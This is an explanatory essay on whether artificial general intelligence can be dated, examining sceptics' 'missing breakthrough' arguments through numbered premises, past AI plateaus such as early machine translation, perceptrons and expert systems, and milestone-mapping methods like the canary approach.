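# Plateaus, missing breakthroughs and whether artificial general intelligence can be dated

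## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they aim to build one, and many forecasters have predicted a date, or a range of dates, for its arrival. Some analysts think these dates are worthless. They believe that AGI needs ideas far beyond current methods, that progress will stall until those ideas are found, and that nobody can say when or whether that will happen.

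The roboticist Alan Winfield illustrated this view in The Guardian in 2014 by putting the gap between the computers of the day and human-level AI on a par with the gap between existing spacecraft and ones that could travel faster than light. The comparison is about the kind of gap more than its size. Engineers can keep making rockets faster, but outrunning light would take new physics. The comparison is also ambiguous, because relativity rules out faster-than-light travel altogether. Readers may take Winfield to mean that AGI is a long way off, that it depends on a discovery nobody can schedule, or that it is impossible.

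John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, told lay readers in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and "therefore it cannot be predicted when human-level intelligence will be achieved". In lecture slides, he answered the question of timing with "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." He also rejected some ways of doing more of the same (computers a thousand times faster, more hand-written facts, bigger neural networks). The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a similar argument.

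People still make this argument about newer technology than McCarthy had in mind. A recent forum essay, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, names six problems that basic research would have to solve first: hierarchical planning, continual learning (learning that continues after training ends), learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. The essay argues that large language models have made no progress on any of them, so AGI is as far away as their solutions. It adds that the timing of those solutions is hard to predict because progress in basic science is hard to predict.

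### AGI, plateau and breakthrough

The phrase "across most or all cognitive tasks" doesn't specify how many tasks a machine must match people on, or which people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It divides cognitive ability into ten areas, following a standard psychological theory of human cognition, weights them equally, and counts only a score of 100% as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. OpenAI's founding charter uses a different standard, which is most economically valuable work. Surveys of researchers often ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

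Forecast dates shift by decades depending on how the milestone is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organization RAND, reports that AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The researchers' median date for the full automation of labor, which sounds nearly the same, was 2116.

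The choice of definition also determines whether AGI is still in the future. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The paper used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to judge the claim against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under Google DeepMind's ladder of capability levels, under psychological test batteries, and under definitions based on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the question stayed open for lack of evidence that AI was replacing labor. One author did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts are provisional, but they clearly differ across definitions.

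The term "AGI" is confusing partly because people use it to cover both generality and level of intelligence, which Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out are separate properties. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who counts generality alone can say that AGI came years ago, and OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that its new model might qualify as AGI. The claim that AGI lies beyond present methods makes sense only if AGI requires both generality and a high level of intelligence.

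A plateau is a stretch in which more work along the same lines yields little further progress. "Programmatic plateau", which is not an established term, means a plateau across a whole research program rather than one company's disappointing model. A plateau is different from a dead end. Sarma and colleagues separate whether the present trajectory will continue from whether it leads to the right destination, and a sceptic can answer yes to the first and no to the second. The forum essay *A Bear Case*, which assessed the leading models of early 2025, takes this position, predicting continued progress but no route to AGI by any known approach. So neither steady improvement nor a stall would by itself settle whether the sceptic is right.

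A conceptual breakthrough, as opposed to engineering, is a new idea that makes possible what more effort on the old methods could not. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, argues that much of the progress in AI has come from doing a lot more of the same, though people imagine that it comes from great intellectual leaps.

### Three ways of building AI

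In the oldest of the approaches relevant here, people write the rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviews experts and turns what they know into a program called an expert system. McCarthy's example is MYCIN, a 1974 program that identified bacterial blood infections and recommended treatments. It outperformed medical students and practicing doctors within its limits, but those limits were severe. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, symptoms and treatments but none for patients, doctors, hospitals, death, recovery or events happening in time. It could not take account of anything its builders had left out, so its users had to supply the common sense.

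A neural network learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. It consists of a large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as the word "cat". Training software compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. For years researchers mostly trained each network for one task, such as labeling images or playing Go. A network trained this way could be far better than any person at its task but was useless for anything else.

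Current methods train a very large version of the same kind of network in stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. That is also a single task, but doing it well takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world, so the model can then attempt almost anything that people can put into words. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. On problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code, this teaches the model to work through long chains of reasoning. 80,000 Hours illustrates the effect with a set of science questions written to need a PhD in the field. GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023, while o1, which OpenAI made in 2024 by applying reinforcement learning to an existing model, got 70%,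 about the level of the PhDs. Developers have since let models use more compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a model) on each question. They also run models as agents, inside software that lets them use tools and carry a task through many steps.

People disagree about what counts as "current methods". Reinforcement learning for reasoning did not seem to work before 2023, and 80,000 Hours counts it as a new paradigm, adding that new drivers of progress have appeared every couple of years. If each of these counts as a current method, the category keeps growing and it is hard to say what current methods can never do, but if each counts as a breakthrough, then breakthroughs have been fairly frequent lately.

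### Later, undatable or never

Winfield's comparison fits three conclusions, and people who share the premise that AGI needs new ideas often slide from one to another.

The mildest version of the claim is that AGI will come later than its promoters say. Many who want a new approach claim only this, and they give dates. Yann LeCun holds that language models of the present type cannot reach human level. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he nonetheless said that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade", with a chance of much longer. Sarma and colleagues assign AGI dates from the mid-2030s to the 2040s to researchers who want targeted innovations, and dates in the 2050s or later to those who expect deep learning to hit fundamental limits.

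McCarthy concluded that nobody can give a date for AGI. He did not claim that it is distant, since five years was one of the two possibilities on the slide. The 2007 article describes two lines of research, one imitating human biology and one formalizing common sense, and McCarthy expected both to succeed eventually. The slide's wording, "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years", could mean two things. The weaker meaning is that nobody can name a particular date, which still allows a forecaster to give a timeline, meaning a probability distribution over the date at which AGI arrives. Even a very wide timeline can help a government decide how much to spend on preparing for the next ten years. The stronger meaning is that no distribution, however wide, has better support than any other.

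The last conclusion is that AGI will never come. McCarthy mentions the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who called AI impossible, and people who reasoned that since AI had not yet reached human level, it never would. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that some commentators still deny the possibility. Such a claim needs a different kind of support from a forecast, so *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) puts dated predictions in one class, and puts impossibility claims and claims that AI requires some fundamental new understanding in another.

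### The argument in numbered premises

Armstrong and colleagues recommend bringing an argument's hidden assumptions into the open, because that shows where the real disagreement lies. McCarthy's "therefore" hides at least one: that ideas nobody has had yet arrive on no schedule. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. AGI needs some capacity X.
2. Current methods cannot produce X.
3. Nobody knows what would produce X.
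4. Nobody can date the arrival of an unknown idea.

Therefore nobody can give a date for AGI.

Testing the argument requires specifying X. One example is long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring and retaining new information. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for it, even though the total score doubled between the two models. Premise 1 is automatically true under their definition, because a system that scores zero on one of the ten abilities cannot reach 100%. Under a definition based on economically valuable work, premise 1 is an open question, because a system might do the work without long-term memory storage, for instance by keeping written notes.

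Premise 2 also has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, current methods cannot produce X directly but might still help researchers find what would. The date of the missing idea would then depend partly on how fast present AI improves, which people can measure. To rule this out, the sceptic must also claim that current methods cannot invent their own successor, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a key variant of the sceptical view. McCarthy thought that an AI system could in principle raise its own intelligence by working on AI, but that in 2007 the field was not yet advanced enough for this to begin.

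The premises do different work, so a failure in one does not have the same effect as a failure in another.

| Premise that fails | What would then be true | What happens to the conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI needs X | A system without X could still match people across most cognitive tasks | "Later" and "undatable" both lose their support, unless the sceptic finds another X |
| 2. Current methods cannot produce X | More compute, data and engineering would supply X | "Undatable" falls, because those inputs follow trends; "later" needs a separate argument that the trends are too slow |
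| 3. Nobody knows what would produce X | Somebody has a plan that would work | "Undatable" falls, because a plan has stages that people can time; "later" may survive, because the stages take years |
| 4. Nobody can date the arrival of an unknown idea | A forecaster can put defensible probabilities on a discovery that nobody has made | "Undatable" falls in its strong meaning; "later" may survive, with a wide timeline |

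Premise 3 can also be partly false. LeCun has proposed a specific alternative design, meant to learn abstract representations of the world by observing it instead of by predicting text. If his design is right, somebody already knows what would produce X, but nobody can be sure of that until the design works.

If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows, but it is narrower than its defenders sometimes claim. It counts against forecasts that date AGI by extending the progress of current methods. It gives no reason to expect a long wait, because an idea whose arrival nobody can date might come next year. Going from "nobody knows when" to "not soon" requires another premise about how long such ideas usually take, which is itself a forecast.

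"Never" does not follow from the four premises. It requires a stronger claim than premise 4, namely that the missing idea will not arrive however long people wait. One defence of that claim is that no machine could have X. Winfield's comparison with faster-than-light travel would amount to this defence if a law of nature also ruled out AGI. The other defence is that a machine could have X, but people will never find out how to build one, either because the problem is beyond their ability or because they will stop looking.

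## How earlier AI methods stalled and what could be seen beforehand

Critics have claimed before that the methods of their day could not produce some necessary capacity. They said this of machine translation around 1960, problem-solving by search in 1965 and 1973, simple neural networks in 1969, and expert systems in the 1980s. All four methods did stall. Their history shows what the early stages of a real plateau look like and how wrong critics can be about what follows.

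### Machine translation

The first translation programs looked up each word in a stored dictionary and used grammar rules to choose endings and word order. In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated such a program on a small set of chosen sentences. The output ("Gasoline is prepared by chemical methods from crude oil") was stiff but clear. Funding followed, and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), a logician who surveyed the field, reported an estimate that about 150 people in the United States worked on machine translation in 1958, at a cost of about $1.5 million.

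The US National Academy of Sciences later set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the agencies paying for this research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) prints four newer systems' translations of a Russian article on space biology next to the sentences from 1954. The older sentences are easier to read. In the newer translations, guinea pigs appear as "maritime piglets" and cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". Readers of raw machine output in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. Correcting the output by hand didn't help much, because the Air Force's corrected translations cost $36 per thousand words, while outside human translators charged $33. The government had spent about $20 million in ten years, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of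 useful machine translation".

The 1954 demonstration had misled people because its sentences avoided the hard part of translation, which is choosing between the meanings of an ambiguous word. Ordinary text is full of such words, and a dictionary and grammar often give a program no way to choose. Bar-Hillel had explained this six years before ALPAC, in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, using the sentence "The box was in the pen" from a story about a child who has lost a toy box. Readers know at once that the pen is a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No translation program of the time had access to that fact about size. Bar-Hillel considered supplying such facts but dismissed the idea, because the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" and there is no end to what people know. For example, anyone who knows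 that a room holds eight chairs also knows that it holds more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on.

Bar-Hillel also criticized how researchers judged their progress. Suppose a program cuts the possible translations of a twenty-word sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. The remaining eighty come from four words with three possible meanings each (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81), which the program's methods could not handle, so the job looks closer to done than it is. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the belief that the last fifth of a problem takes a fifth of the work.

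In 1962 Bar-Hillel wrote that a small but apparently growing minority of researchers thought machine translation had reached an impasse and needed "a radical change in the whole approach". Anthony Oettinger (1963), who had built an early mechanical dictionary and later sat on ALPAC, agreed with the main points of the criticism. A year after ALPAC reported, Nelson (1967) found only a few American institutions still running machine-translation projects.

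Victor Yngve of MIT, one of the researchers ALPAC consulted, believed that machines would have to understand a text to translate it well. He was convinced that fully automatic translation would become feasible some day, but said it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could get the knowledge they lacked. McCarthy later took the same position on AGI. Translation researchers did eventually get the missing knowledge.

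### Single-layer perceptrons

Early AI had two rival schools, which Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus describe as one using logic and the other statistics. The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s, belonged to the statistical school. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. After each mistake, a training rule adjusts the weights. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, the rule will find one. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) quotes a 1958 New York Times report that the US Navy expected the machine to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of its existence.

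In their book *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that there were simple things it could not do. The best-known example is exclusive-or, which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights *a* and *b* and the threshold *t*. Four conditions have to hold:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so *t* is at least 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so *a* is greater than *t*.
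- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so *b* is greater than *t*.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so *a* + *b* is at most *t*.

Since *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*, their sum is greater than 2*t*. Since *t* is at least 0, 2*t* is at least *t*. So *a* + *b* must be greater than *t*, which contradicts the last condition. No weights work, so more training, more data or faster computers cannot help. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square. A perceptron can only divide the square with one straight line, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

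A second layer solves the problem. One unit outputs 1 when at least one input is 1 (OR), and another outputs 1 only when both are (AND). A third unit computes OR minus AND, with a threshold of one half, and gets all four cases right.

The plateau was real only for networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Researchers already knew that more layers could compute more, but they lacked a good way to train the extra layers, because the perceptron rule doesn't show which middle units caused a mistake. Minsky and Papert suspected that extending the perceptron to many layers would be sterile, but they presented this as an intuition to be checked. Many people treated it as part of the proof, and interest in neural networks of every kind fell.

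### Search and the combinatorial explosion

Programs from the logic school mostly solved problems by search. They listed the possible steps from the starting point, then the possible steps from each of those, and so on until a path reached the goal. This worked well on small problems. The Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook.

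The trouble is that the number of paths multiplies at every step. With ten options per step, the totals look like this:

| Steps | Paths | Time at a million paths per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10,000 | a hundredth of a second |
| 10 | 10 billion | just under 3 hours |
| 16 | 10 million billion | about 317 years |

If each step of a search offers ten options, the number of paths grows tenfold with every step. This is called the combinatorial explosion, and it means that a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further in the same time. A rule of thumb, or heuristic, for ignoring bad options helps much more. If a heuristic cuts the ten options at each step to two, ten steps involve only 1,024 paths. But somebody has to know which options to ignore, and a chess player's knowledge of which moves to ignore doesn't help in chemistry.

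Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to assess the field, and he put this at the center of the *Lighthill Report* (1973). He found that problem-solving programs worked only when programmers had built in a lot of human knowledge about the problem. After some 25 years of research, the best chess programs played at the level of English county club members, and most of their skill came from the people who had written the formula for judging positions. Lighthill admired Terry Winograd's program, which could discuss colored blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English, but he thought the combinatorial explosion would prevent its methods from being extended to a much wider world.

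McCarthy pointed out in a review that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field, yet Lighthill's forecast was better than those of some insiders. Scientists had written to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill reported the opposing view, that nobody should expect general systems able to learn and organize a large body of knowledge in the twentieth century, and correctly sided with it. He also refused to base anything on speculation about the years after 2000, which was wise, since his report misjudged computer recognition of handwriting, describing it as apparently "completely out of reach".

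### Expert systems

Builders of expert systems accepted that programs needed human knowledge and gave each one as much as they could about one narrow field. Lighthill had praised an early example, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds from laboratory measurements. In the 1980s companies took up the approach, and the governments of Japan and the United States funded large AI research programs.

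The systems were brittle, often failing in situations their designers had not anticipated. Mitchell attributes this to experts relying on knowledge they are not aware of having, which they therefore cannot dictate to the person writing the rules. MYCIN, for example, had no entries for patients or death. Each rule added to fill such a gap can conflict with any of the existing rules. A system with 100 rules has 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and one with 1,000 rules has 499,500, about a hundred times as many. Most pairs never conflict, but the person writing the rules still has to find the ones that do.

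Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in a 1986 book that rules could not capture expertise, because experts mostly size up a situation without consulting rules. In 1984, when enthusiasm for AI was high, the computer scientist Drew McDermott was already worried about funding. In a passage that Mitchell quotes, he imagined funding collapsing five years later and everyone hurriedly renaming their research projects. The collapse came about five years later, and Mitchell, who finished a PhD in 1990, was advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off job applications.

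### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

Hubert Dreyfus had by then been predicting disappointment for two decades. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) examined research on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. In these areas, an early success on something simple was usually followed by bold predictions and then very little progress. In 1957, for example, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program he had written with Newell and Shaw lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves.

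Dreyfus considered two explanations for the stalled progress. It might be like approaching the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last, or like climbing a tree to reach the moon, where the method can never reach the goal. He favored the second because of how people think. A chess player notices that a rook looks weak before working through moves. People also leave a word's meaning vague until they need to settle it, and they can see which parts of a problem matter. Dreyfus argued that digital computers can't work this way because they need everything spelled out.

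Dreyfus used the example of betting on horses. The horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A machine that tried to check every fact of this kind would never finish, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes lose to a person who noticed one. Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could not handle most everyday activity, including the use of language, but he did not rule out AI on some other kind of machine.

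| What Dreyfus held in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The field's short-term predictions were far too optimistic | Held: a computer first beat a reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline |
| Context and ambiguity would defeat programs that need everything spelled out | Held for programs with hand-written rules |
| The limit of what digital computers can do might be near | Failed |
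| Digital computers cannot handle natural language or varied, distorted patterns | Failed |
| Intelligent machines would have to be non-digital | Failed, since neural networks run on digital computers |

In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong and colleagues judge that Dreyfus was often right, and for the right reasons, but that he pushed his conclusions too far and did not foresee that researchers would find new methods. One reader objected that anyone who always predicts that something won't happen will be right until it does. This is a fair objection to Dreyfus's prediction alone, but it is weaker against his reasons, because he said which tasks would cause trouble and why, and those tasks did cause trouble.

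Dreyfus's mistake was to conclude that no digital computer could do what the programs of his time could not. Papert, replying in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), complained that Dreyfus took an inability to imagine how an algorithm might work as a reason to think that none could. Dreyfus even quoted a suggestion for what was missing, from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon suggested a computer that worked naturally with patterns and vague similarities, and whose individual components did nothing easy to describe, which fits a neural network fairly well. Dreyfus assumed it would need new hardware, but it needed only different software. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) rates neural networks as better than people in all of Dreyfus's four areas except problem solving. The slides date from May 2024, a few months before OpenAI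 released o1, a model trained to reason through problems.

The moon comparison, which outlasted the rest of the argument, illustrates what Dreyfus, using a term of Bar-Hillel's, called the first-step fallacy, the mistake of treating any improvement as a step along a continuous road to AI. Dreyfus was still making this criticism in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Mitchell restated the fallacy in 2021 as the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, and noted that people had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 in turn as steps toward general AI.

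Mitchell describes three other related mistakes. People expect machines to find easy what people find easy, but seeing and walking have proved harder to automate than chess. Researchers name programs and tests after human abilities, such as "reading comprehension", which makes the results sound more general than they are. They also assume that intelligence needs only a brain and no body. This third assumption is the least clearly a mistake, since language models without bodies now do a lot of intellectual work.

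The first-step objection is right that a success may not lead to further progress, but it would apply equally well to a success that does. A better test is whether improvement on one task brings improvement on others that nobody worked on. Deep Blue's skill at chess did not transfer to other tasks. Later language models have improved on many tasks at once, which is hard to reconcile with the comparison to climbing a tree. Yet a system can improve broadly and still make no progress on a particular ability, as happened with GPT-5 and long-term memory storage.

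### What ended each stall

Neural networks recovered in two stages. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. It replaces the perceptron's hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. It then works backward from the error, layer by layer, to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. The core mathematics dated from 1970, only a year after *Perceptrons*. The networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well on simple examples but did not scale up to complex problems. That changed around 2010, which Mitchell attributes to huge datasets from the web, fast parallel chips and better training methods. Most of the ideas that ended the plateau were decades old by then.

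An observer in 1995 could easily have misjudged what was holding neural networks back. The networks had already disappointed people twice, and nothing in their performance showed that they now mainly lacked data and compute.

Translation needed a new approach, as Bar-Hillel had said. Researchers stopped writing rules and trained programs on large collections of human translations, later using deep networks. The universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought absurd now exists in a rough form, because a model that learns to predict enough text picks up a lot about the sizes of boxes and pens. Warren Weaver had proposed in 1949 that a program could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for an intelligent reader, who brings knowledge to the text. He was right that this knowledge is needed, but he did not expect a machine to get it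 from other text.

ALPAC recommended research on language for its own sake, along with practical aids for human translators. This was a large change of direction, because most funded research on computers and language had been aimed at full-scale translation (Hutchins, 1996). The committee described a trial by the German armed forces in which translators made a third fewer errors when they worked from specialized word lists of the kind a computer could print.

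Search recovered in chess mainly because computers became much faster, though better versions of the old formulas also helped. In Go, which has far more options per move, the breakthrough came when researchers used a neural network to judge positions instead of writing the criteria by hand. Expert systems have not recovered. Nobody has yet produced general intelligence from hand-written rules, and the researchers who revived AI in the 1990s used methods that learn from data and aimed at specific tasks.

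None of the warnings included a good estimate of how long the stall would last. Most stalls lasted decades, but for different reasons, and even someone who understood perfectly why a method had failed could not have predicted from that how long progress would take to resume.

### Signs a judge can reuse

A proof of a limit is the strongest sign that a method will stall, and also the easiest to apply too broadly. The proof that a single-layer perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or is still correct, but it doesn't cover networks with more layers. When a proof shows that current methods cannot do something, it is worth checking exactly which systems it covers and whether a small change, such as adding a layer or a tool, would take a system outside it.

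Cost that grows faster than the problem shows up in arithmetic before it shows up in results. The useful number is how much one more step multiplies the cost. If the factor is ten, faster hardware buys a few more steps and then runs out. The sign is a reliable warning about the method as it stands, and it stops applying when somebody finds a way to cut the number of options, as happened in Go. (Scaling laws make it possible to ask a similar question about current methods.)

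Success only on toy cases is a more ambiguous sign. John Pierce, who chaired ALPAC, warned that small-scale experiments with language had "proved seriously deceptive", and the 1954 translations and Winograd's blocks both support his warning. But neural networks also succeeded only on simple examples for about two decades, and they were not at a dead end. To tell the difference, researchers can remove a restriction, for instance by using unselected text, and see whether a larger version of the same system recovers the lost performance. In the 1990s nobody had the resources to run that test on large enough neural networks.

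Upkeep that rises with each addition can be measured in the hours people spend on it. If each new ability takes experts longer to add than the last, the method will stop advancing when the experts or the money run out, however good its demonstrations are. Expert systems were vulnerable to this problem from the start because people had to write every rule. Pretraining is much less vulnerable, since a model picks up many abilities that nobody wrote in, but the problem can return wherever developers have to build a separate training exercise or fix for each new task.

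## Listing what is missing and mapping what depends on what

Bar-Hillel's criticism of machine translation was useful because he named something programs lacked, ordinary knowledge about things like the sizes of boxes and pens. If someone says AGI needs breakthroughs but doesn't name them, nobody can check whether they have happened. A list of missing abilities can be checked item by item. Working out which abilities depend on which others then helps show which matter most.

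### Forty limits of deep learning

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, compiled such a list for *Deep limitations?* (2021). In 2019 and early 2020, Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies all current methods. Fifteen worked in machine learning or computer science, and the rest came from philosophy, psychology, neuroscience, mathematics and engineering. Cremer asked them, for example, what deep learning would never be able to do, and why nobody could yet automate writing the discussion section of a scientific paper. Cremer defined the target, high-level machine intelligence, less strictly than the usual surveys do, as performing like an average adult on tests of the abilities that economically relevant tasks require.

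The experts named 40 limits. Some were specific technical faults, such as adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool a network), while others were as broad as conscious perception. Cremer kept the experts' own wording, so some items overlap. Cremer chose the experts for the variety of their arguments, so the list doesn't show how common each opinion was in the field.

Optimists in the sample thought that skills such as reasoning and planning might emerge from larger networks with more data and compute. Pessimists thought that essential insights were missing, and gave grammar as one example. Optimists thought either that deep learning would achieve grammar, rejecting premise 2 of the numbered argument (current methods cannot produce X), or that intelligence didn't require it, rejecting premise 1 (AGI needs X).

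Cremer then looked for issues that both sides used to support their own case, and found five:

- **Abstraction:** do neural networks form abstract concepts effectively?
- **Generalization:** is their success on examples they have not seen before a good reason for optimism?
- **Explanatory models:** does AI need compact models of cause and effect, and can deep learning build them?
- **Planning:** will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
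- **Intervention:** does a system have to learn by acting on a complex, real environment, and can deep learning support this?

Experiments can help answer all of these questions. Cremer suggests that pessimists set tasks that would make them more optimistic if solved, and that optimists try to solve those tasks with deep learning.

### The canary method

A list of missing abilities doesn't show which ones matter most. If ten abilities depend on one other, a breakthrough on that one could lead to ten more. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed a way to find such abilities, which they named after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. A canary is a milestone on which many other capabilities depend, so reaching it is an early warning of faster progress. They suggest that deep learning was one, since it arguably made possible surprisingly quick advances in translation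 and in image and speech recognition.

The method has four steps:

1. **Choose the event.** It can be a technical achievement such as high-level machine intelligence or a social effect such as the manipulation of voters by chatbots.
2. **Ask experts for milestones.** Few people are experts on the route to human-level AI, so the questions should stick to what each person knows. Machine-learning researchers can describe the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists can describe human abilities that they think machines lack. Each limit then becomes a milestone, which is the ability to overcome it.
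3. **Draw the dependencies.** Experts from different fields discuss the milestones and draw an arrow from A to B if progress on A would allow further progress on B. They can also use a stricter kind of arrow, which means that B is impossible without A.
4. **Pick out the canaries.** These are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, along with any bottleneck, meaning a milestone that is the only way to reach something important.

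To illustrate the method, Cremer and Whittlestone turned the limits from Cremer's interviews into a table of 34 milestones and drew arrows between them. For example, they supposed that forming abstract concepts helps a system reason about things it cannot observe, which in turn helps it reason about causes. They named three canaries. The first is representing the world in separate, reusable parts, so that a system can attach a symbol to a part and use it elsewhere. The second is flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge, retrieve it and use it in new situations. The third is positing unobservables, or using concepts that do not appear in an image, such as number or intention.

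This is a demonstration more than a finding, because Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves instead of convening a group of experts. Their 2020 version, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, used the same interviews but named only two canaries, leaving out unobservables. It cited an earlier survey in which experts were willing to accept many different relationships between AI milestones.

They admit several other limits. A poorly understood milestone probably consists of several smaller ones, and new research may add arrows that turn an ordinary milestone into a canary. Maps of distant, vaguely defined events are less reliable than maps of narrow ones. An inaccurate map could direct attention to the wrong research, and even an accurate one could speed up the progress it was meant to warn of. The warning might also come too late to help if everything that depends on a canary follows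 quickly. They still think a map is better than none, since researchers already rely on private, unstated maps when they choose what to work on.

### A worked example with five capabilities

Cremer and Whittlestone explain the arrows around flexible memory in detail, and four of them are enough to show how a map works. Suppose that AGI required only five capabilities and that every arrow were strict. The arrows in this table are theirs, but the lengths of time are made up.

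| Capability | What it depends on | Years of work once that is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Compact representations | Nothing | Already reached |
| Flexible memory | Compact representations | Unknown |
| Reinterpretation (revising old conclusions when new information arrives) | Flexible memory | 1 |
| Continual learning | Flexible memory | 2 |
| Planning with long delays between action and reward | Flexible memory | 3 |

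The last three depend on memory for similar reasons. A system cannot revise or add to knowledge that it has not stored, and it cannot learn from a reward that comes months after an action if it has kept no record of the action.

Different teams can work on the last three capabilities at the same time, so all of them will be ready three years after flexible memory arrives. AGI is therefore five years away if memory takes two years, and 23 years away if it takes twenty. Halving the work on planning, from three years to one and a half, would bring AGI only one year closer, because continual learning would still take two years. Nearly all the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive comes from memory, and good progress elsewhere does little to reduce it.

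The map also affects how to combine probabilities. The forum essay *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI* proposes asking people to forecast research problems such as continual learning and hierarchical planning separately. Suppose that flexible memory has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and that if it does, each of the three capabilities that depend on it has an independent 90% chance of following in time. Each capability then has a 45% chance overall, and the chance of getting all three is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 36%. Multiplying the three overall chances (0.45 × 0.45 × 0.45) would wrongly give about 9%, because it ignores that the three mostly succeed or fail together.

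If flexible memory turns out to be unnecessary, because an agent can write notes and read them back, the other three capabilities depend only on compact representations, which already exist. In that case, AGI is three years away and the map contains no unknowns. This estimate comes from changing the arrows on the map, with no change in the facts about memory research.

Notes might also be good enough for planning and reinterpretation but not for continual learning. Flexible memory would then have one outgoing arrow instead of three, and anyone who only counted arrows would stop tracking it. But AGI would still require it, which is why the method includes a check for bottlenecks as well.

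Hendrycks and colleagues think current workarounds for memory are inadequate. Developers give a model a very large context window (the amount of text it can consider at once) and put everything it might need there. This is expensive, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated context. They call such substitutes "capability contortions" and warn that these can mislead people about when AGI will arrive. As with premise 1, how much this objection matters depends on the definition of AGI.

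An average score can hide a bottleneck. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90% on their scale while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also uses geometric means, which multiply scores instead of adding them, so one very low score pulls down the whole result. On retrieving stored knowledge, GPT-5 scored 67 for fluency and 0 for avoiding made-up facts, which gives an ordinary average of 33.5 but a geometric mean of about zero. Multiplying makes sense if all the abilities are strictly necessary, but it exaggerates the effect of a low score if one ability can partly substitute for another.

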